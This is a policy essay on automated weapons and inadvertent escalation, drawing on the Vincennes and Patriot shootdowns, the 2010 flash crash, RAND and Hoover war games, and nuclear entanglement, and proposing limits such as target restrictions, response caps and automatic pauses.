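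In *Delegating war initiation to machines* (2024), Deeks considers how very fast weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, pressure governments to let machines respond. She argues that doing so may effectively delegate the decision to start a war, which raises the question of whether a country's own law lets its leader do that. In the policy brief, she urges senior leaders to give clear instructions on when such delegation is proper. If a president approves an automatic mode that can counter-attack, that approval may be the last human decision before a war. It should be scrutinised as such, though at present it could look like a routine decision about equipment.

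### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military aircraft. The crew concluded that a fighter was descending towards them. Seven minutes after take-off, the captain ordered the crew to fire two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

*Blaming Men Not Machines*, in Time, reported that Navy leaders had feared investigators would blame the ship's Aegis system. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry found instead that the crew had misread Aegis data on the aircraft's height, speed and bearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The airliner was climbing inside a civilian air corridor. Fogarty partly blamed stress and a tendency to fit new information to the attack the crew already expected. The captain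 of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had judged the aircraft to be no threat.

The inquiry led the Navy to plan changes to the displays and psychological tests for Aegis operators, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The defence secretary approved the findings of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) and ordered an administrative censure withdrawn, and nobody was disciplined. The planned changes to the displays suggest that "human error" is only part of the explanation. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so senior officers relied on someone to read numbers from a small display and call them out correctly during a gun battle.

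The case is good evidence for Work's view that better automation might have prevented the shootdown. Software reading the track data directly would not have reported the climbing airliner as diving. But the airliner came from a partly military airfield, was approaching a ship in combat and did not answer the ship's radio warnings. If engineers had treated those facts as enough to show hostile intent, an automatic system would still have shot it down, even with accurate data.

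The American government's first account also repeated the crew's errors. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour, outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasted these claims with Fogarty's findings that the aircraft had been climbing steadily at 400 to 475 miles per hour, within the corridor. Iran took the case to the International Court of Justice and did not openly attack American forces in response. In the 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability, according to The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents.

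### The Patriot batteries in 2003

The Patriot shootdowns during the invasion of Iraq went wrong in nearly the opposite way. In March 2003 a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The American crew saw the symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

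An inquiry by Britain's Ministry of Defence, published in 2004, found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, because they covered types from all over the world and not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew could not see the wider airspace. The Army had also trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

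On 2 April another Patriot unit killed an American Navy pilot after mistaking his F/A-18 for an Iraqi ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later reviewed Patriot's performance and counted nine engagements of enemy missiles during a period in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so few real targets, even a very accurate system will raise mostly false alarms. If every flight passed a battery, and the system recognised all nine missiles but mistook one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile, crews would see about 41 false alarms and nine real ones. An operator who trusted every alarm would be wrong more than four times in five.

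The crew of the Vincennes misinterpreted largely correct data, while the Patriot crews accepted incorrect information from their system. Adding an operator would therefore not reliably prevent either kind of mistake. Operators are most useful when they have time and a separate source of information, such as a flight schedule or a radio link to headquarters. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little of either.

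### Five thousand encounters

Warships constantly meet foreign aircraft and vessels, so even a small chance of error in each encounter adds up. A fleet of 50 ships, each with 100 encounters a year, would have 5,000 encounters in total. If an automatic system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing wrongly in each one, the chance of at least one wrongful shot that year would be 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. If an operator or a second system stopped nine in ten of the wrongful shots, the chance would fall to about 5 per cent.

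Few wrongful shots start wars, but if one in twenty did, the unchecked system would create about a 2.5 per cent risk of war each year, or more than one in five over a decade. The error rate is invented, and a real one might be much lower in peacetime and much higher in a crisis, when crews expect attacks and software is set up for them.

The calculation assumes that encounters are independent, but a shared software fault would link them, as it would at the identical border posts. Suppose an update has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault that causes a wrongful shot in one of every hundred encounters, and the software otherwise never errs. The average risk per encounter is still 1 in 10,000. The chance of any wrongful shot during the year falls to about 1 per cent, but if the fault is there, the fleet will fire about 50 wrongful shots unless somebody switches the system off.

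The operator's check can also fail for the same reason as the system. The 5 per cent figure assumes that the operator catches nine in ten errors of every kind. If half of the errors reach the operator as a convincing missile symbol, like the one the Patriot crew saw, and the operator catches only one in ten of those, the yearly risk rises to about 22 per cent. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), argues that teaming people with machines would not be enough to prevent unintended harm. It adds that in complex systems whose parts affect each other immediately, operators may not see what has gone wrong until it is too late.

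Testing can't easily establish that a system is safe enough. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 realistic encounters without a wrongful shot. To get the fleet's yearly risk down to 1 per cent, the rate has to be about 2 in a million, and showing that with the same confidence takes 1.5 million tests without a wrongful shot. Simulators can run that many, but only with situations that somebody thought to include. Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, warn that realistic tests of a military AI system may not be possible until people have made decisions with it and seen the consequences. They also point out that an error in one component can spread to others that depend on it, so testing each part separately is not enough.

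### Limits by target, area and default setting

The most promising limit is to let machines fire automatically only at incoming munitions, never at crewed aircraft, ships or launch sites. Intercepting a munition seldom gives the other side a reason to escalate. Attacking a fighter would require an order from the ship's captain. The disadvantage is that the fighter gets to launch first. This matters less than it once did, because many anti-ship missiles have a range of 100 km or more, so an attacking pilot may never come close enough for the ship's automatic defences to stop the aircraft.

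A rule about munitions would not have saved the Tornado, because the battery's software had classified the aircraft as a munition. The rule also needs narrow criteria based on the weapons an opponent has. Speed alone is not enough, because many cruise missiles fly about as fast as a jet. Altitude can help, since few pilots fly five metres above the sea. Slow attack drones are harder to tell from light aircraft, but a person usually has time to decide whether to fire, since a drone flying at 180 km/h takes ten minutes to cover 30 km.

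Limits on where a system may fire automatically help when it misclassifies a target. A navy could forbid automatic fire in civilian air corridors, over foreign territory and beyond a set distance from the ship. The corridor ban would have prevented an automatic system from shooting down Flight 655. An enemy might attack through a corridor, so the crew would have to watch it closely and decide for themselves whether to fire. The distance limit is not enough on its own, because the zone moves with the ship and can end up covering another state's coast. The forbidden areas have to be fixed on a map, and where states dispute a border, they should include the land or water that the other side claims.

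Forces can also keep automatic weapons inactive by default. Khachatryan, writing for the Center for International Policy, wants systems to fall back on conservative modes, such as surveillance only, when conditions are uncertain. A commander would then switch on automatic fire for a particular threat and a short period. If the fleet in the example used automatic fire in only 500 of its 5,000 encounters, the system's yearly risk of a wrongful shot would fall from 39 to 5 per cent. This matches the improvement from the check that stops nine errors in ten, without relying on an operator to notice a mistake in time.

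A weapon kept on standby may be off when the crew needs it. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors while the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby. The Vincennes was in the same waters a year later, and her crew knew that the Stark had waited and been hit. Switching a weapon on can also make it fire by mistake. In his book *Army of None* (2018), the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre writes that the Patriot unit in the F/A-18 case had kept its launchers on standby. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, and the system fired at once because it was still in automatic mode. A weapon put on standby should therefore also be switched to manual control, so that making it ready and allowing it to fire require separate orders.

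Uncrewed vessels could work under much stricter limits than crewed ships, because holding fire risks only equipment. A navy could order its uncrewed patrol boats never to fire automatically at anything that might have people aboard, and accept that it will sometimes lose a boat. The Pentagon's directive, by contrast, gives uncrewed vessels a broader exemption from senior review than it gives crewed ships.

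## How exchanges between machines could outrun commanders

In 1988 no Iranian weapon fired back automatically at the Vincennes, so the government in Tehran could choose its response, and it went to court. Suppose the far shore of the strait also has automatic weapons. The loss of the fighter might trigger a missile within seconds, and the ship's system would treat that missile as a new attack. The two governments would then have to stop an exchange already under way. The claim that people can still decide on escalation depends on the governments having time to stop it.

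### The flash war argument

In *Army of None*, Scharre warns of a "flash war", by analogy with the flash crash that hit American stock markets in 2010. Each side gives its weapons rules for answering threats. Even if the rules are sensible and thoroughly tested, engineers can test them only against guesses about the enemy, since rivals keep their software secret. When two such forces meet, a defensive move by one can trigger a response from the other, and the exchange may go through many steps before commanders on either side learn of it.

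Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, apply the argument to swarms of armed drones that face each other at close range during a severe crisis. The software has a split second to respond to signs of an attack, because a side that waits may lose its drones before it can use them. It might make the drones dodge or counter-attack. A false sign, such as a glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame or a sudden turn by the other swarm, would be enough to trigger a response. Altmann and Sauer argue that nobody could rehearse such an encounter or work out every outcome beforehand, so it could turn a crisis into a war.

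They contrast this with the Cold War, when American and Soviet warning systems several times reported nuclear attacks that were not happening. Sunlight reflected off clouds caused one false alarm, and a training tape caused another. People checked and held back each time. They had time to do so because bombers took hours to arrive and ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes. Operators with the same doubts could do little in an exchange that took seconds.

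The argument assumes that both sides have automatic weapons within reach of each other, and Altmann and Sauer accept that the mechanism doesn't work against an opponent without them. It also assumes that both sides have allowed those weapons to fire at something besides incoming munitions. Two guns that only shoot down missiles won't fire on each other unless one misidentifies the other's interceptors as an attack. The main danger therefore comes from automatic counter-attacks of the kind that Deeks and colleagues expect.

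### How fast an exchange grows

In a simple model, each response is *g* times the size of the one before, responses come at intervals of *t*, and people need time *T* to notice the exchange, understand it and stop it. By the time they can act, *T*/*t* further responses have followed the first, and the latest is *g* to the power *T*/*t* times as large as the first. If each response is 1.2 times the last, responses come every 30 seconds, and people need 10 minutes, the twentieth further response is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times as large as the first. If each response is instead 0.8 times the last, the twentieth is about 1 per cent of the size of the first, and the exchange has in effect died out by itself.

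| Each response relative to the last (*g*) | Time between responses (*t*) | Time people need (*T*) | Latest response relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 30 seconds | 10 minutes | 38 times |
| 1.2 | 15 seconds | 10 minutes | about 1,470 times |
| 1.05 | 15 seconds | 10 minutes | 7 times |
| 1.2 | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.8 times |
| 1.2 | 30 seconds | 2 minutes | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 30 seconds | 10 minutes | about 1 per cent |

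These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has published a measured value of *g* for a real force, and a real exchange would not grow smoothly. But in the model, the rule for responding matters as much as speed. Doubling the speed makes a growing exchange far worse but ends a shrinking one sooner. Cutting *g* from 1.2 to 1.05 more than offsets the doubled speed.

Few governments would order their weapons to hit back 20 per cent harder each time, but they could get that result by accident. Suppose both sides order their systems to fire one missile for each incoming missile. If both systems overcount the incoming missiles by 20 per cent, because they mistake debris and decoys for missiles, every reply will be 1.2 times as large as the last. A rule that looks proportionate therefore needs a safety margin for bad sensor data.

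The effect of one side's rules also depends on the other side's. Altmann and Sauer give the example of an out-of-print biology textbook whose price on Amazon reached $23.7 million within weeks in 2011, because two sellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed the price and worked out that one program set its price at 0.998 times its rival's, and the other at 1.27 times its rival's. The first rule was cautious, since it only slightly undercut the competitor, but together the two rules raised both prices by about 27 per cent in each cycle. At that rate a $100 book costs more than $20 million after 52 cycles.

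A cautious state could have the same problem. If its opponent's weapons reply with 1.27 times the force they receive, the exchange will grow unless the state's own weapons reply with less than about 0.79 times what they receive. One side can therefore make an exchange fade without the other's agreement, but it needs more restraint against a more aggressive opponent, and it probably won't know how aggressive the opponent's software is.

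### The crash of 6 May 2010

The stock market crash is the usual evidence that fast programs can run out of control together. The joint report by the American securities and futures regulators, published in September 2010, traced it to an investment company's ordinary decision to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that aimed to make its sales 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

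High-frequency trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly began reselling them, largely to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The company's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster, although there were few real buyers. In a similar sale earlier that year, the company had used a mix of people and programs that did consider price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, compared with 20 minutes for the whole sale on 6 May.

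At 2.45 that afternoon, software at the Chicago exchange where the futures traded detected that further sales could cause a cascade and paused futures trading for five seconds. Some of the pressure to sell eased and buyers returned. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. But the pause covered only the futures, and many individual shares went on falling for several minutes. Some changed hands for a cent. The Dow Jones index lost nearly 9 per cent within minutes and regained most of it in less than an hour.

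How much the company's sale contributed to the crash is still disputed. American prosecutors later blamed part of it on a London trader who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016. An enemy could similarly use decoys to provoke automatic weapons.

The case supports the first half of the flash war argument well. Programs that seemed reasonable individually produced a result nobody wanted, faster than people could understand it. The remedy is harder to apply to war, which has no operator who can halt both sides, as Scharre, Altmann and Sauer all point out. The exchange could stop every trader at the same moment, so none gained an advantage from the pause, and all of them had agreed to its rules and wanted the market to survive. The exchanges could also cancel more than 20,000 trades at absurd prices afterwards, whereas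 a missile strike on a ship can't be undone.

Pauses have not fully solved the problem even in finance. Altmann and Sauer noted in 2017 that small crashes still occurred daily and that experts disagreed about whether the improved safeguards would prevent another large one. The five-second pause in 2010 worked because other programs and traders were ready to buy. A government would need far longer, since two navies might take several minutes just to find out who fired first.

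### RAND's war game

No automated exchange of this kind between two armed forces is publicly known, so most of the military evidence comes from war games. Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND ran a war game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) in which China faced the United States and its allies, including Japan and South Korea, and every country had large numbers of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Junichi Fukuda described the moves in a December 2020 article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research and grant-making body.

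China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States replied with a cyber attack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, the Chinese side's central AI decision-support system. The attack had a limited effect because the carrier relied little on modern technology. The American and Japanese fleets then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which both Japan and China claim, and set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy.

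RAND found that players on both sides used such settings to show resolve. Putting a fleet on full autonomy signals that it will respond to an attack immediately. But the signal works because commanders give up time to decide, and they do so when a crisis is already tense. In this game, the Chinese players only watched the exercises.

China's AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, which baffled the American players, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down some of their uncrewed aircraft. The United States and Japan decided this was unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, causing the first deaths in the game. China replied with a full missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties.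 When the game stopped, the American players said they would have considered attacking China's carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Fukuda puts more weight on two other causes: the Americans could not understand a move that software had chosen, and the Chinese players thought attacks on uncrewed craft carried little risk. The sinking of the submarine, which caused the first deaths, followed a human decision. The game is therefore better evidence that machines can lead people into escalation than that machines will escalate by themselves in seconds.

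The researchers also found that escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, as on the American and Japanese side. It was most likely when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire, as on the Chinese side. The drawback of the safer arrangement was that the Chinese players kept the initiative and largely determined when the conflict escalated.

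One game can show that a sequence of events is plausible, but not how likely it is. Other players might have ignored the lost aircraft, and RAND did not rerun the crisis without autonomous systems for comparison. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, add that war-game players tend to favour action. Players who expect a crisis may escalate more readily than ministers who would have to live with the result.

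### The Taiwan game at the Hoover Institution

Another game tests what happens when an automatic defence goes wrong. Its archive record, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, lists participants from government, the armed forces, industry and universities. The players' briefing, the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), sets the crisis in 2026. The United States has promised Taiwan new missiles, China has rehearsed an invasion, and Chinese vessels surround an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. Chinese militia boats have fired on an American helicopter without hurting anyone. Crews are exhausted, and their defences respond too slowly to the growing number of threats.

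The group's commander asks to switch on an AI system that links the defences of all his ships and chooses which targets to fire at. It has passed its tests but has never been used in a crisis. It can wait for a person to approve the use of force or work fully autonomously, which makes the ships 25 to 30 per cent more effective because they engage targets faster. Only the president can authorise it. The players act as the senior officials who advise him, and he has told them to protect American lives first, then the ships, and then to avoid escalation.

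Joshua Keating, a correspondent for Vox, describes in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026) how he later played in a version in which his team ran China's side. His team kept the system, which had been 95 per cent accurate in tests, in human-in-the-loop mode, but a few days later it malfunctioned, fired on an American vessel and killed some of those aboard. American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy, and the American president was soon close to declaring an alliance with Taiwan and stationing troops there.

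*Human vs. Machine* (2024), the organisers' paper on a version of the game with 107 national security experts, makes clear that they wrote the malfunction into the game. The game therefore provides no evidence about how often such systems fail. It does draw attention to a weakness in relying on a setting that requires human approval. The setting is partly software, so a fault can defeat it unless engineers add a separate physical lock that keeps the weapon from firing.

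After the malfunction, the crisis in Keating's game grew over days through ordinary political decisions. Unlike in a flash war, people had time to intervene, but they made the crisis worse. This suggests that leaders need more than time to control an escalation. They also need a believable explanation of what happened and a way to accept it without appearing weak.

Every group in the session Keating attended kept a person in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. The players knew that full autonomy was available, so this is modest evidence that fighting can be automated while people still decide on escalation. But the players were in a Washington conference room, and the captain of a ship under attack might choose differently.

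### Why a physical war has pauses

The case against the flash war argument is that ships and missiles take time to move, even if machines can decide in milliseconds. An anti-ship missile flying at 1,000 km/h needs three minutes to cover 50 km. If each side replies only after a missile has hit, and each response is 1.2 times the last, the responses are less than twice as large after ten minutes. People could still intervene before the exchange had grown much.

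The time between an attack and the reply depends heavily on what triggers the reply. A system that fires back when it detects a launch, or when a radar locks on to its ship, doesn't wait for the missile to arrive, so the interval may shrink to 30 seconds or less, whatever the distance. Governments can preserve the delay that the missile's flight time provides by requiring counter-attacks to wait for a confirmed hit, but they can't apply that rule to interception, which is pointless once a missile has landed.

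Software can also shorten a strike's flight time without breaking any rule about who may fire. Stephen Herzog of the Middlebury Institute gave Keating the example of a conventionally armed American long-range missile that fails at launch. A battle-management system might reassign the target to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. That would be efficient, but Herzog thought it could leave China seconds rather than minutes to judge whether it was under nuclear attack. A person who approved the target might not realise how much the choice of submarine mattered.

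Finite missile stocks also limit such exchanges, though the limit may be high. Two warships with 96 missiles each would run out within ten minutes if the first response were a single missile and the exchange grew 1.2-fold every 30 seconds. By then, people would have little left to stop. But warships usually have to return to port to reload, so the next round between these two could be days away. Armies face similar delays because they must bring up fuel, ammunition and spare parts.

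These limits make it unlikely that machines could fight a whole war before anyone intervened. But the machines could still sink both ships and kill hundreds of people in the first ten minutes, and the governments would have to decide what to do next while angry and poorly informed. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let machines launch nuclear weapons, but it lists machine speed among three ways AI could make people more likely to choose war.

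Sceptics can also cite the Belfer Center at Harvard, which thinks senior American officials would probably restrict fully autonomous weapons during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan because of the risk of escalation. An experiment in *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers the sceptics some support. Players with at least ten years of national security experience faced a simulated crisis, and the organisers randomly varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI. The balance of AI capability had little effect on how much risk of escalation they saw. But the players had time to think, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen before people had a chance to think.

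Cyber operations have fewer natural pauses. A program can respond to another across the world in less than a second, and it doesn't use up shells or missiles. If replies came every second and each was only 1 per cent larger than the last, the exchange would grow about 390-fold in ten minutes. Fukuda treats automatic defences in cyber and electronic warfare as the clearest case where people have to be out of the loop, because any delay would make the defence fail.

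The calculation exaggerates the danger in one respect. Damaging cyber attacks usually depend on access that took the attacker months to obtain, so a program can't launch a bigger attack each second unless those attacks were prepared in advance. The risk is greatest where a state has already placed harmful code in many of its rival's networks and software controls how much of it to activate. Leaving that decision to people would barely slow the state's defense, because purely defensive measures could stay automatic.

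### Capping the responses

According to the model, it could help to make responses smaller or less frequent, or to help people act sooner. A cap on the size of each response works even if nobody knows the opponent's rules. If neither warship may fire more than two missiles in any response, the exchange in the example uses about 40 missiles in ten minutes instead of nearly all 192. A cap on the total is firmer, because a ship that may automatically fire only six missiles at anything other than incoming munitions will stop counter-attacking after the sixth, whatever the other side does.

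An enemy who learned of such a cap could use it up with cheap decoys and then attack, so the cap should apply to counter-attacks and not to interception. Once the cap was reached, the crew would have to order any further counter-attack themselves and might miss some opportunities, but the ship could still defend itself against incoming attacks.

A cap on the number of missiles also doesn't limit what kind of attack a machine makes. In RAND's game, the allies responded to the loss of uncrewed aircraft by sinking a single submarine, which was the first act that killed anyone. A numerical cap would have allowed it. Commanders need to add rules about what a machine may attack in return, for example that it may never respond to the loss of equipment by attacking a crewed vessel.

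Responding too weakly can also be dangerous. In December 2023 George Mason University adapted the Hoover game to compare a human team with one that followed generative AI's advice. According to the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the human team was proactive and at times aggressive, while the AI's advice was more cautious and defensive. In the game, China invaded Taiwan when it faced the AI-advised team and backed down when it faced the human team. This was one game, and both teams were choosing a policy for a whole crisis. A cap on automatic fire still lets a president respond strongly later, so it weakens deterrence less than a cautious government would, provided the opponent understands that a strong response is still possible.

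### Pausing without a referee

No outside authority can impose a pause on two navies as the Chicago exchange did on all its traders, but one navy can achieve part of the same effect by programming a pause into its own system. For instance, after three automatic counter-attacks, the system could stop attacking and wait ten minutes for a person to renew permission, while continuing to intercept missiles. If the opponent's weapons are only reacting, they will then have nothing to react to, and the firing will end.

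If the opponent is attacking deliberately, the pause gives it ten minutes without any automatic counter-attack. Commanders can't reliably tell during the first minute whether an attack is deliberate. Whether the pause is worth the risk depends on how well the unit can defend itself during it. A destroyer with plenty of interceptors can probably wait. A shore battery that can protect itself only by destroying the enemy's launchers may not survive, and its commander will be tempted to shorten the pause or remove it.

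The pause should also begin automatically. If a system fires until somebody orders it to stop, jamming its radio will prevent the order from arriving. Its permission to counter-attack should therefore expire unless somebody renews it, so that jamming makes it stop. Carey proposes expiring permissions for areas of a battlefield, and they could work in the same way for replies to an attack.

A pause is most useful if the two governments can talk during it. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly they exchanged messages. But the other side may refuse to talk. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. An automatic pause therefore shouldn't depend on the opponent answering a call.

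### Who may stop and who may widen

Armed forces can also shorten the time people need to halt an exchange, by letting many people order a halt but very few widen the exchange. Much of the ten minutes in the model is spent passing information up the chain of command and waiting for an answer. That delay should remain for a wider attack, because a head of government ought to decide on it, but an order to stop counter-attacking need not go that high. If the officer on watch could give that order in two minutes, the responses in the example would only double before they stopped.

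This division fits well with the claim that automated fighting can be kept separate from decisions on escalation. Machines would intercept, a counter-attack would be possible under a strict cap, and any reply against new kinds of target or a new area would need a named person's approval. This applies to physical attacks the rule that Deeks and colleagues recommend for cyber attacks. Its weakness is that the watch officer may stop a justified defence by mistake, or may be too afraid of losing the ship to stop anything. Exercises could at least show how officers behave when software is firing and the reason is unclear.

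Keeping swarms far apart at the start would also help, because it would give people time to ask what is happening. Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement among the leading military powers that would limit encounters between autonomous weapons, especially swarms, and forbid using these weapons to attack nuclear weapons. They doubt that states would accept the loss of military capability, and they prefer a general ban. But a state that refuses to limit its swarms seems at least as likely to refuse to ban them, so the narrower agreement looks easier to reach.

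*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, in the Texas National Security Review, suggests starting more modestly with an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the rules that the American and Soviet navies adopted in 1972 to prevent incidents at sea. It would create a forum for states to share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy. The article also argues that states are less likely to need machine-speed responses when they are confident that enough of their nuclear weapons would survive an attack. That confidence relieves the pressure on national leaders to respond quickly, but a ship's crew would still face that pressure when a missile was approaching.

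Some precautions may be worth taking unilaterally. In March 2024 Breaking Defense reported on a tabletop game by CNAS and the Hoover Institution about uncrewed craft operating near Chinese ones. The experts who played concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for their own drones and vessels even if China refused to do the same, or agreed and then broke its promise. The growth model supports this conclusion, because a smaller reply from one side reduces the next reply from the other, provided the opponent's system recognises the smaller reply as smaller.

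## How an opponent reads an act by a machine

An opponent can misread the size of a machine's reply, as well as other aspects of what it does. People keep control of escalation only if the opponent interprets the machines' actions roughly as those people intended. No order to a machine can ensure this, because the opponent's leaders decide for themselves which acts count as escalation.

Staff officers who write a drone's limits can only guess at what opposing leaders would treat as escalation. Those leaders may hide their thresholds, change them, or not know them until something happens. Whether an act is tactical or escalatory therefore depends partly on people outside the officers' command, so no rule the officers write can settle it.

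The objection is sound, but it applies to human soldiers too. American leaders misjudged what would bring China into the Korean War, and no software was involved. The objection means that no one can guarantee automated fighting will stay separate from human decisions on escalation, but it doesn't show whether machines make misreading more likely or more dangerous than it already was.

### How ordinary fighting can threaten nuclear forces

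In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992), the American political scientist Barry Posen argued that conventional war could create pressure to use nuclear weapons, even without an accident or a leader who wanted nuclear war. He examined a possible war between NATO and the Soviet Union. NATO's navies would have hunted Soviet submarines north of Norway, some of which carried nuclear missiles. Its air forces would have destroyed radars and missile batteries to let their bombers through, opening gaps that nuclear bombers could also have used. Soviet leaders would have seen part of their deterrent disappear without knowing whether NATO meant to destroy it.

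Posen argued in *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982) that leaders could resist these pressures only if they recognised them beforehand. Recognising them in advance is harder when software picks the targets hour by hour, because nobody sees the whole list before the strikes begin.

Acton, Li and Zhao (2018), in *Reducing the Risks From Nuclear Entanglement*, note that a state may be unable to tell whether its opponent is hunting its attack submarines or the ones that carry nuclear missiles. They expect uncrewed underwater vehicles to make this problem worse, partly because commanders may use them more aggressively when no crew is at risk.

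### A radar with two jobs

James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, studies "entanglement", the overlap between nuclear and conventional systems. Many radars, satellites and communication links serve both kinds of forces. In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), he calls a strike on one of them an "incidental attack" if the attacker only wants to win the conventional war.

*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) describes several ways in which such a strike could lead to nuclear escalation. The victim may fear losing its nuclear forces unless it uses them soon. It may also wrongly conclude that a nuclear attack is coming, which Acton calls misinterpreted warning. Or it may expect no immediate attack but fear that it is losing the sensors it would need to destroy enemy missiles later, and so act while it still can. Acton identified this last danger, the "damage-limitation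 window", in American planning. He later added that an American attempt to disarm Russia or China would almost certainly fail, but that political leaders might not fully understand this.

To see what autonomy changes, suppose two nuclear-armed states are fighting a conventional war over an island. One sends 20 radar-hunting drones, similar to the Harpy, over the other's coast to open a path for its bombers. Each drone searches a marked area for an hour and dives into any radar whose signal matches a library of air-defence radars. The officers who approved the search wanted to destroy the small radars that guide missiles. But one large coastal radar both tracks aircraft for the air defences and watches the waters from which submarines would launch nuclear missiles. Its signal is in the library, so a drone destroys the radar.

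For the attacking force this is a success, since the drone stayed in its area and hit a military object. In the other capital, officers see a hole in their nuclear warning and have to work out why the enemy made it. Suppose they had put the chance that the enemy was preparing a nuclear attack at 1 in 100. An enemy who was preparing one would probably blind this radar first, say with a 90 per cent chance. How alarming the loss is then depends on how often they think an enemy with only conventional aims would have hit the same radar:

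| What the officers believe about a conventional enemy | Chance it would hit this radar | Chance of a nuclear attack, after the loss |
|---|---|---|
| It picks targets carefully and avoids warning radars | 5 per cent | about 15 per cent |
| Its drones attack every radar they find | 50 per cent | about 2 per cent |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern would hold for other numbers. An indiscriminate search hits the radar ten times as often as a careful one, but the victim can infer less about the attacker's intentions from each hit. When a careful force hits the radar by mistake, which is rare, the strike looks deliberate. After any hit, the victim loses the warning the radar provided. It may disperse its launchers or put bombers on alert whatever it believes about the attacker's motives, and the attacker may mistake those steps for preparations to fire.

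A human planner could have ordered the same strike, but a planner working from a list of sites would have seen the coastal radar listed and could have asked a superior. The drones' operators learn which radar a drone has chosen only when it attacks, or later if jamming has cut the link.

The danger is greatest if the victim plans to launch its missiles on warning, before any warhead lands. In 2019 Acton thought China might be moving towards such a posture. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites a 2025 Pentagon assessment that China operates several large warning radars and infrared satellites. It considers automated retaliation unlikely, so Chinese leaders would probably still decide whether to retaliate, but perhaps within minutes. The Pentagon's 2019 report on China acknowledged that attacks on command centres for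 conventional missiles could inadvertently weaken nuclear command and create pressure to use nuclear weapons or lose them, according to Defense News' *Why the Pentagon must think harder about inadvertent escalation*.

### Strikes that did not lead to nuclear war

In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked Russian nuclear warning radars at Armavir and Orsk, severely damaging the one at Armavir, according to *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition* (Acton, 2024). This Carnegie Endowment commentary argues that Orsk was too far away to support Russian operations in Ukraine, and that Ukraine's missiles had been getting through to Crimea even while the Armavir radar was working. The United States told Ukraine it was concerned. *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024) reports that American officials feared Russia would see the attacks as an attempt to weaken its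 nuclear warning. Since 2020 Russia's published nuclear policy had listed attacks that would undermine its nuclear response among the possible grounds for nuclear use, but by early June Russia did not appear to have responded to the strikes.

A year later, Ukraine used 117 small drones hidden in lorries to attack Russian air bases, and damaged or destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia's response was again conventional.

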